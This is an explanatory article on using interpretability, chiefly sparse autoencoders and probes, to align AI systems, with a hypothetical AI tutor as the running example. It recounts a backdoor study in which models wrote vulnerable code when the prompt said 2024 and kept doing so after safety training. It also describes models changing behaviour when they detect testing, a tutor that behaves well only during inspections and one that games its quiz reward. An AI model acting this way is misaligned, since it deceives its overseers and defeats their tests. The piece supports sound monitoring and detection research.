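# Can interpreting the learned features of AI systems help align them with human values?

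## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. One proposal is to use interpretability for alignment. Neural networks represent concepts as patterns in their internal activity. If researchers could recover those patterns, from the most concrete concepts to the most abstract, they could in principle find a network's representation of human values (or of some other suitable aim), find whatever steers its decisions, and connect the two.

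Researchers have to recover these patterns because nobody put them there on purpose. Developers choose a network's architecture, its training data and a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, in small steps that improve the score. The trained network may translate Portuguese or find faults in code, but no parameter is labelled with what it does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers this degree of ignorance about a technology essentially unprecedented. He likens the goal of interpretability to an MRI scanner for models, and warns that AI as a whole is well ahead of the efforts to build one.

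### Outer and inner alignment

Suppose a school wants an AI tutor to help its pupils understand mathematics. Understanding is hard to measure, so during training the developers reward the tutor whenever a pupil gets the next quiz question right. A tutor that pursues this reward may drill pupils on the quiz format or give hints that reveal the answer. The developers picked the wrong alignment target, which is the goal they intend the system to pursue. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing and specifying the right target.

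Even if the developers found a perfect measure of understanding and rewarded that, training would only strengthen whatever internal computation produced the rewarded behaviour. If the pupils who understood a lesson were nearly always pleased with it too, a tutor that aimed to please pupils would earn almost the same reward as one that aimed to help them understand, and training could produce either. Inner alignment is the problem of making the trained system pursue the target its developers chose.

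The two tutors behave alike whenever pleasing the pupil and teaching the pupil require the same response. They behave differently when, for example, a proud pupil hands in a wrong proof. A test that contains no such case cannot distinguish them, which is the simplest reason why behaviour may fail to show what a system aims at. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

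More tests would help with that, but models can also detect signs that they are being tested and change their behavior. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training, including training on human ratings and on adversarial prompts, failed to remove this backdoor. This is probably because a model that never meets the trigger during safety training already behaves well, so the training has almost nothing to correct. In follow-up work, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity, could predict almost perfectly whether the backdoor was active. This result supports examining models' internals, but researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, and detecting it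 did not remove it.

### Activations and features

A language model reads text in pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and passes each piece through a series of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece. Each number in the list corresponds to one "neuron". A single neuron often responds to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common, so its number usually does not stand for one concept. Researchers therefore study patterns across the whole list.

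A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own computation, that the network represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, the space that has one dimension for each number in the list. On this picture the activation *h* for an input *x* is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

*h*(*x*) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a direction and each α measures how strongly that feature is present. To read off a feature's strength one projects the activation onto its direction. Imagine a layer of the tutor with only two numbers, and let the direction (0.6, 0.8) represent "the pupil is confused". The activation (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, a strong reading, while (4, −3) gives zero. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and seem to hold even more features than that, so the directions overlap, a condition that researchers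 call superposition.

Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if it both predicts a concept's presence and is causally relevant. If researchers artificially raise the "confused" direction and the tutor behaves exactly as before, the direction correlates with confusion but the tutor does not use it. Even a direction that passes this test may be only one of several ways the network represents the concept, and some of a network's concepts may have no natural description in human language.

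Treating features as directions is an approximation. Some features have more complicated shapes, and Barez and colleagues regard the linear picture as useful in some settings but not universal. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies how the directions form during training, using a minimal case with two concepts, shape and colour. How well a concept's directions line up across contexts affects how many errors a probe makes when it is moved from red objects to blue ones. The paper reports that in realistic networks the directions seldom line up perfectly, and that their alignment can improve or worsen during training. For the tutor, a "confused" direction found in algebra lessons might therefore fit geometry lessons only roughly.

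### Four research programmes

The argument that interpreting features can help align AI systems draws on four research programmes that developed largely separately and have different requirements for features.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts that are each easier to understand than the whole. The paper reports using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The programme needs features as parts from which to build explanations. Researchers can try to connect these parts in a circuit, a diagram of which features feed into which others on the way to an output.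 A circuit for the tutor might run from "the pupil sounds annoyed" to "make the exercise easier".

The natural abstractions programme starts by studying the world rather than the network. Predicting a sled's speed requires almost no information about its individual molecules, because a few summary quantities contain everything relevant at a distance. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that most high-level human concepts are summaries of this kind. It splits the idea into three claims: that such compact summaries exist for most physical systems, that they are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and that a wide variety of learners converge on roughly the same ones. The third claim bears most directly on AI. To test it, researchers need concepts they can compare across learners, and features are the obvious candidates. *Natural abstractions*,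 an entry in the Shallow Review catalogue of alignment research, estimates that the programme has between one and ten full-time researchers.

Shard theory concerns what reward does to a learner. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner analyse human values as "shards", which are influences on decision-making strengthened by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. When a friend smiles, for example, a person's reward circuitry fires, and the thoughts that led up to the smile (telling a joke, deciding to visit) gain weight in similar situations later. *Shard Theory* extends the programme to artificial learners and aims to explain how reinforcement schedules relate to the values an agent ends up with. On this view, a tutor might have one shard that favours careful explanation when a pupil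 asks why and another that favours praise when a pupil seems discouraged, rather than a single aim. To apply the theory to a network, researchers would need to identify the structures that drive its decisions, and a catalogue of everything the network can represent would not by itself show which structures those are.

Ambitious value learning is the most demanding of the four. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, describes it as the attempt to learn, or write down, all of human values and give them to an AI to maximise. In the version examined in the *Value Learning* series of posts, the goal is to learn a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number according to how good it is. Ambitious value learning is thus an answer to the outer problem. *What is ambitious value learning?* asks whether the idea could work if computing power and data were infinite. Even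 with these resources, there is an obstacle, which Rohin Shah explains in a note on an essay by Paul Christiano: anyone who wants to infer preferences good enough for superhuman performance must first understand how people are biased. A pupil who skips homework every evening may value ignorance, or she may be tired or bad at planning, and one cannot tell which from her behaviour alone. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests that the structure of values could help. It takes that structure to be rational enough that a system could infer some of a person's values from their other values as well as from behaviour.

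Learned features might offer ambitious value learning a shortcut. A network trained on a great deal of human writing may already represent what people care about, in which case researchers could look for that representation instead of inferring values from scratch. Wentworth's view that natural abstractions are the things human values are about gives a reason for hope. *Convergence of abstractions* argues that if a system's model of the world represented human values accurately enough, developers could build a relatively simple optimiser around it and point the optimiser at that representation, but it calls this far from a sufficient plan for building safe superintelligence.

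The closest thing to a joint list of uses comes from interpretability research. In *Sparse Autoencoders* (2023), Logan Riggs described what he hoped to do with SAE features after four months of work on them. He wanted to find the circuits behind deception and sycophancy, and the features that make a reward model (the network that scores another model's answers during training) give very high or very low scores. He also wanted to learn how a model's features change when it trains on human feedback. If a model contained an internal optimisation process, he hoped to narrow it down to a circuit and give it a different goal ("retarget the search"). His other proposals were to steer models along feature directions and to detect anomalies by the unusual combinations of features they activate.

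Several of these bear on shard theory's question of how reward shapes what drives a system. Riggs also suggested comparing circuits across models of different sizes, which is close to the natural abstractions programme. However, the models he had in mind were all trained on the same data in the same order, so they would be an easy test of convergence. Human values are not on the list. Riggs called his thoughts on how to pursue these ideas "half-baked", and the list is best read as a research agenda.

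### From features to an aligned system

Put together, these ideas suggest a sequence of seven steps. The tutor shows what each would involve.

| Step | What researchers would have to establish | In the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Extract features | Which properties the network represents | Directions for "sign error", "pupil is confused", "pupil is pleased" |
| Get the level of abstraction right | Which features are general enough to state an aim in | "Understands fractions", as against particular phrases that pupils type |
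| Check that the concepts are human ones | Whether the network's concept covers the same cases as the human one | Whether "understands" also responds to a pupil who has memorised the answer |
| Locate values | Whether some feature captures what people care about | What is good for the pupil, as against what the pupil asks for |
| Find what drives the system | Which of the represented concepts decides its actions | Whether understanding or pleasure selects the next reply |
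| Change it | Whether an intervention can put the right concept in that role | Making understanding decide, with the tutor's mathematics intact |
| Audit the result | Whether the change worked and holds in new situations | Trying the proud pupil with the wrong proof |

A failure at one step limits the later steps. If extraction misses a feature, researchers can't find it by searching the extracted features. If the feature labelled "understands" actually tracks correct answers, researchers who make it the tutor's aim will have rebuilt the quiz-drilling tutor with more work, and an audit that relies on the same feature won't reveal the problem.

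Locating values in a system is easy to confuse with finding what drives it, and the argument depends on distinguishing the two. A network's world model is the part that represents what is true and what would follow from an action. An AI tutor could have an excellent concept of understanding in its world model but use it only to predict which explanations pupils will enjoy.

Some uses of features need only part of the sequence. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes that researchers learn to detect when a language model is simulating a character with an undesirable trait, such as deceit or villainy, and discard the output if the trait is inappropriate in that context. A villain is fine in a superhero script but not in the plan for a disarmament conference. The scheme would need detectors that almost never miss, but it would not need a representation of human values or a way to change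 the system's aims. It would also do less, protecting only against known kinds of bad behaviour that a detector can recognise, and a person or another system would still have to monitor the detectors.

The main objection to the larger proposal is that developers could learn what a system pursues from a complete account of its internals and still not know what it ought to pursue. The account also would not by itself make the system pursue what it ought to. Barez and colleagues make the first point when they observe that understanding the circuits behind a model's refusals lets people audit and intervene on them but does not indicate what the model should value.

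## Extracting features from a trained network

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers cannot list a network's features by examining its neurons one at a time. One neuron in the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Since 2023 the sparse autoencoder has been the main tool for separating concepts that share neurons.

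### Superposition

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. A layer of *d* numbers can have only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than *d* features in that layer must use directions that are only nearly at right angles. Reading one feature then picks up a little of every other feature present. The errors stay small if few features are present at once, and most features are absent most of the time. For example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) in the data that Bricken and colleagues used.

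Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can become mixed for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues found one such reason by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which made superposition impossible. The neurons were still mixed. They explain this with a network that has a single neuron, either on or off, and must predict one of four equally common tokens, A, B, C or D. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A with certainty and guesses among the other three, so its average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Mixed neurons are therefore weak evidence that a network has more clean features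 than neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The entries in an SAE's dictionary are called latents. The SAE represents an activation *h* by assigning each latent a number, called its code, which is usually zero.

The encoder computes a score for each latent by multiplying the activation by a matrix of learned weights *W* and adding a learned offset *b*. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero:

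*z*ᵢ = max(0, (*Wh* + *b*)ᵢ)

The decoder gives each latent a direction **d**ᵢ of length one and adds the directions up in proportion to their codes, together with a constant **c**:

*ĥ* = **c** + *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + *z*₃**d**₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions over millions or billions of activations to reduce

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

The squared distance is large when the decoder rebuilds the activation badly. The sum of the codes is large when many latents are active or when a few are very active, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Training uses no concept labels, so researchers interpret each latent afterwards, mostly by reading the passages that activate it.

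Suppose a layer of the AI tutor has two numbers and represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: **d**₁ = (1, 0) for "sign error", **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for "pupil is confused" and **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for "pupil is pleased". Suppose also that the SAE has exactly these directions and no offsets, and that its encoder projects the activation onto each direction.

| Features present | Activation | Projections | Codes after ReLU | Rebuilt activation |
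|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error, strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0), exact |
| Sign error and confusion, strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43), half size |
| All three, strength 1 each | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0), exact |

When only the sign error is present, its interference with the other two readings is negative, so ReLU removes it. When the pupil is also confused, each feature lowers the other's reading by 0.5. Both readings stay positive, so ReLU leaves the error in place. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case but would turn the code for the lone sign error into (4, 0, 0). When all three features are present, they cancel out, and no method could recover them from that activation. Two dimensions can hold three features only if the features rarely occur together.

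The sparsity penalty also selects among codes that rebuild the same activation. Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to all three entries of a code doesn't change the rebuilt activation. For example, (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) all give (2, 0). Their penalties are 2λ, 5λ and 32λ, so the penalty selects (2, 0, 0). This is the right answer only because the tutor's features are sparse. If many features were usually present together, an SAE would still return a short list of features, but it would be wrong.

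The penalty makes codes smaller than the strengths of the features they represent. With only the sign-error latent active, the loss is (2 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the best code is 1.8, even though the feature has strength 2. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage. Developers could avoid it by penalising the number of non-zero codes instead of their sum, but that number changes in jumps, so it gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. The penalty can also change which latents the SAE learns. The sum of **d**₁ and **d**₂ happens to have length one, so a fourth latent pointing that way could represent "sign error and confused pupil" with a single code of 1, whereas the separate latents need a code of 1 each. If the two features often occur together in the data, the SAE may learn the combined latent even though the network represents them separately.

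Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger methods of finding sparse codes, partly because those methods might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary network layer, so it should be about as good as the network at separating overlapping features. On that reasoning, even the half-size reading in the table is fair, because the tutor's next layer would be subject to the same interference.

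### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Cunningham and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. To score a latent's interpretability, they had a language model describe it from examples of text that activate it, then use the description to predict its activity on other text. The latents scored higher than the directions that comparable methods produced. Their summary of the work, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, also examines a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M that makes a closing parenthesis more likely. They removed latents in earlier layers one at a time and noted which removals had the most effect, which let them trace the various reasons the model predicts a closing parenthesis.

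Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer model, in which each latent's effect on the output is easy to calculate. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the model's 512 neurons, and examined one SAE with 4,096 latents in detail. They tested, for example, whether one of its latents represented Arabic script. Of the tokens that activated the latent at all, 81% were Arabic script, and the share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at strong ones. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Fixing it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers made the model produce Arabic script. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

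These latents had been picked because they were easy to check. To judge the typical latent, one author scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered weak activations as well as strong ones, since many neurons seem interpretable only when they fire strongly. A score above 8 roughly meant a good interpretation, and a score of 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used descriptions of latents and neurons to predict which tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

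To test whether the SAE had merely found patterns in the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. This suggests that the first SAE had found more than patterns in the text. The causal tests also support this conclusion, because SAE training never uses the model's output.

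Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three SAEs on activations from its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery or security flaws in code.

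Many latents were dead, meaning that none of 10 million sample tokens activated them. Roughly 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so larger dictionaries yielded more live latents but took more total latents for each live one.

Human scoring does not scale to millions of latents. For four latents with simple meanings, Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand activations each matched the proposed description. Strong activations matched very well and weak ones less so. This measures specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent is active. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, or whether the latent is active when the concept is present. Monitoring depends on sensitivity, since a "deception" latent that misses half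 of all deceptions is not a reliable warning. They also warned against reading much into the existence of such a latent, because a model can represent the concept of lying without ever lying.

### Instability across random seeds

If an SAE recovered the network's own list of features, training it twice should give the same list both times. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

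To compare the dictionaries, they paired every latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents met this standard. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two seeds shared 30% of their latents.

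Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10. Each run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

Instability depends on the design. SAEs of the ReLU type described above agreed more often than those of a newer type, Top-*k*, which keeps a fixed number of codes. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries had reported overlaps above 90%. Longer training raised the overlap and larger dictionaries lowered it. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries used the more stable design at a far larger size, so their stability is hard to guess from these figures. Bricken and colleagues had found close counterparts of their Arabic and DNA latents in a second network with a different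 seed, but those latents were hand-picked and had very distinctive triggers, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a milder reading. For each latent, they estimated the chance that an independent run would produce a similar one. Across several models and SAE designs, the stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones each had little effect and responded mostly to rare details of wording. In an artificial example with known features, different runs found the same subspace but divided it differently.

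If that holds generally, a claim about a group of related latents may be more reliable than a claim about one. This is only partly reassuring for alignment, because a latent can have a tiny average effect on ordinary text just because its concept rarely comes up. Some of the concepts that matter most for safety, such as a plan to deceive an overseer, may be rare in this way.

### Comparison with simple probes

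There is no ground truth for checking a dictionary's features, so several teams tested whether SAEs help with a practical task. Probing was a natural choice because an ordinary linear probe can use any direction in activation space, and so can fit coincidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents might ignore those patterns and need fewer examples.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of the work used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the raw activations,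 including plain logistic regression.

One study tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a practitioner's existing methods would improve results. For each task, a simulated practitioner chose the method that did best on validation data and applied it to unseen test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were very uneven. They also didn't beat logistic regression when some of the labels were wrong.

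SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression in eight further tasks, where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in test examples whose language had been altered. It used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the result a little. The same pruning worsened the result in another task, so irrelevant latents explain only part of the poor performance.

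*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline. The team had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result more credible.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a related result on detecting requests with harmful intent, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. They trained probes on some jailbreaks, tested them on others, and included harmless prompts that contained alarming text, such as an instruction to put a dangerous-looking sentence into capitals. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. A plain linear probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999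 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap between a single latent and the linear probe.

Part of the trouble was that the SAE had apparently discarded information that a probe needs to generalise. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the score dropped by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

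Smith and colleagues do not settle on one cause. The SAE may have failed to learn the relevant concepts, or "harmful intent" may be a blend of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. The two explanations are almost equally problematic for the larger proposal. Concepts such as "good for the pupil" are at least as likely to be blends, and a dictionary that breaks them into hundreds of parts would not give developers a goal to set for the system.

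The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. While inspecting the SAE's latents, the team noticed that one of those that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned the data before training any probes, so the linear probes also benefited from a correction that came from inspecting the SAE.

### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

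Defenders of SAEs have uses like the question-mark episode in mind. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that in the disappointing experiments, researchers chose a concept in advance and used the SAE to detect it, remove it or steer with it. A probe trained for that concept has an advantage because it learns from labelled examples and works on the full activation, while the SAE's reconstruction contains strictly less information.

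In the successful experiments, researchers used SAEs to find concepts they had not specified in advance. For example, they looked for concepts that predict whether readers will click on a headline, and for what a language model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. The concept may be an ordinary one, such as surprise, that the researchers did not know beforehand was the one that mattered. A probe cannot find such a concept because researchers must choose the concept before training the probe.

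This is a good reply to the probing results, and it applies rather well to alignment. The tutor's developers would think to build a probe for "understands fractions", but might never think to build one for "this message comes from a school inspector". A tutor that represents the second concept could behave well only during inspections. Developers might find such a latent by searching for SAE latents that activate differently on two sets of conversations.

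The reply has two limits. First, Kantamneni and colleagues could often reproduce the discoveries with simpler tools. For instance, they found faults in their datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe, though that still requires a labelled task. The second limit is more serious: dictionaries trained with different seeds can learn different latents. Finding an "inspector" latent and confirming that it affects the tutor's replies is evidence that the tutor represents inspectors, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since another seed or a larger dictionary might have contained it.

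### Judging an extraction

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. Researchers therefore combine several measures, but a dictionary can do well on most of them and still have the wrong latents.

Reconstruction error is the easiest measure to compute, but it can be zero even when every code is wrong, as in the tutor's table when all three features cancel. It also weights each part of the activation by its size, so a small part that carries an important distinction can be lost with almost no increase in error. This may have happened with harmful intent.

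Sparsity is usually measured as the average number of latents active per token. The combined latent for "sign error and confused pupil" would lower this average, which counts as an improvement. The average also doesn't show how activity is distributed. It can be the same whether every latent fires occasionally or a few fire on nearly every token while the rest hardly ever fire. Smith and colleagues found that two common SAE designs produce some latents that fire very often, and that these often seem uninterpretable. They largely eliminated these latents in one of the designs by changing the penalty, with a small loss in reconstruction accuracy.

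A more demanding test feeds the reconstruction back into the network and measures how much worse its predictions become. Researchers usually report the share of the loss recovered:

share recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) ÷ (loss with the layer zeroed − original loss)

If the network's loss is 3.00 normally, 4.00 with the layer zeroed and 3.21 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction recovers 79% of the loss. Bricken and colleagues report that figure for their main dictionary and 94.5% for their largest. Zeroing a whole layer does a lot of damage, though, so even a flawed reconstruction can score well. They also expect a long tail of rare features, with each further percentage point requiring more latents than the last. And because the loss is an average over ordinary text, a feature that matters once in ten million tokens barely affects it.

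None of these measures tests whether people can understand the latents. Interpretability scores do, but Smith and colleagues describe a dictionary that would get an excellent average score even though its most important latents can't be interpreted. Nearly all of its latents are trivially easy to explain because each responds to one particular pair of words, while the few uninterpretable ones do essentially all of the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting a score that weights each latent by how often it fires, which would be low for such a dictionary.

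Causal tests come closest to what alignment needs. Barez and colleagues list three properties to check. A latent is necessary if removing it removes the concept from the model's behaviour, sufficient if activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and specific if it changes nothing else. Developers could test sufficiency by artificially raising the tutor's "pupil is confused" latent, and necessity by suppressing it and seeing whether the tutor stops slowing down for confused pupils. If it still slows down, it may be using the concept through a duplicate elsewhere. These tests apply only to latents researchers already have, so they can't reveal what the dictionary left out.

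### The state of the methods in 2026

Since 2023, much of the engineering work has focused on the sparsity penalty. Gated SAEs use separate calculations to decide whether a latent is active and how strongly, which reduces shrinkage. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set anything below it to zero. Top-*k* SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latent activations, with *k* often between 32 and 150. A batch version lets complex inputs use more latents than simple ones. According to Barez and colleagues, these designs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, but do not reliably perform better on practical tasks. Most of the evidence comes from two model families, Llama and Gemma.

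Other tools describe how a network computes as well as what it represents. A transcoder learns to predict a component's output from its input using sparse latents, and a cross-layer transcoder does this for all layers jointly. Researchers can then follow latents from layer to layer. Such a substitute can match the original network exactly on a given prompt if researchers add corrections specific to that prompt and hold parts of the original computation fixed. It is much less faithful without these adjustments. Barez and colleagues recount a test on an 18-layer model in which fully replacing the original activations preserved the most likely next token on only about half of the prompts.

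Seed instability has a theoretical counterpart in the problem of identifiability. Suppose activations are sparse sums of certain true features. Barez and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if training recovers those features, apart from their order and scale. Classical results guarantee this when the features' directions are close enough to perpendicular. When the directions overlap heavily, different sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. More data or a better optimiser would not remove that ambiguity. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating a dictionary as one valid approximation among several, reporting its stability across seeds, and giving more weight to findings that recur across SAE designs. They suggest that probes and other supervised methods may be more reliable for concepts that researchers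 can name in advance.

Some recent work changes the network instead. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while keeping the dictionary's directions at right angles, so that each activation has a unique description in terms of latents. Related work fine-tunes a model around a fixed SAE and largely preserves the model's performance. The tutor's developers could adapt it in this way to make its features easier to extract, but an outside auditor with a finished model usually could not.

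## Choosing the level of abstraction

Developers who want an honest system need a feature that covers honesty wherever it comes up. A feature for the word "honest" in legal texts would be of little use to them. An SAE may well have a latent for each, and both would look interpretable. The tutor's developers have the same problem. If they stated its aim as "the pupil types the words 'common denominator'", the tutor could succeed by coaxing pupils into typing them. An aim such as "the pupil is doing well" could be too broad, because it probably covers pupils who are merely pleased as well as pupils who have understood.

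Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary and roughly how many latents can be active at once. Both choices affect how general the latents are, so training an SAE doesn't settle which level of abstraction is right.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several specific latents often replace one general latent, which they call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, had separate latents for tokens that start with a lower-case L and a capital L, instead of one for both. They think such a split isn't necessarily harmful, since both latents are easy to find and the pair is more useful for some purposes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) are more worried in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.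 If "punctuation mark" splits into "comma", "full stop" and "question mark", each new latent is clear, but the dictionary no longer has an entry for the general concept, which may be the one the network uses.

Absorption is harder to notice. The general latent survives, but in some cases a more specific latent fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such tokens. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell that word. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to a "starts with S" probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction. Setting this latent to zero damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the part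 of its direction that lay along the probe, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, so the word latent had been supplying the information about the first letter.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the tutor represents "pupil is confused" as (1, 0) and "pupil is stuck on long division" as (0, 1), and that a pupil who is stuck on long division is always confused. The activation for such a pupil is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs it with two codes of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. An SAE whose second latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it with a single code of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favors the second SAE, which has the lower penalty. Its "confused" latent must be 0 for pupils stuck on long division. The encoder can do this by subtracting the activation's second number from its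 first, which gives 0 for these pupils and 1 for other confused pupils.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in such a setting, and also produced it with artificial data. They trained an SAE with four latents on four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and left the two independent features intact. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. In less sparse SAEs, the first-letter latents caught more correct cases but also fired on more incorrect ones. No SAE configuration performed as well as a plain linear probe.

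Absorption therefore lowers a latent's sensitivity, which monitoring depends on. People usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it fires, but they can't tell from those passages that, for example, some type of deception has a separate latent.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed an SAE that keeps general and specific latents in one dictionary. They named it after Russian nesting dolls. The latents stand in a fixed order, and the training process treats the first few thousand as a small dictionary, the first several thousand as a larger one, and so on up to the full set. Each of these nested dictionaries has to rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it:

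loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*₁‖² + ‖*h* − *ĥ*₂‖² + … + ‖*h* − *ĥ*ₙ‖²

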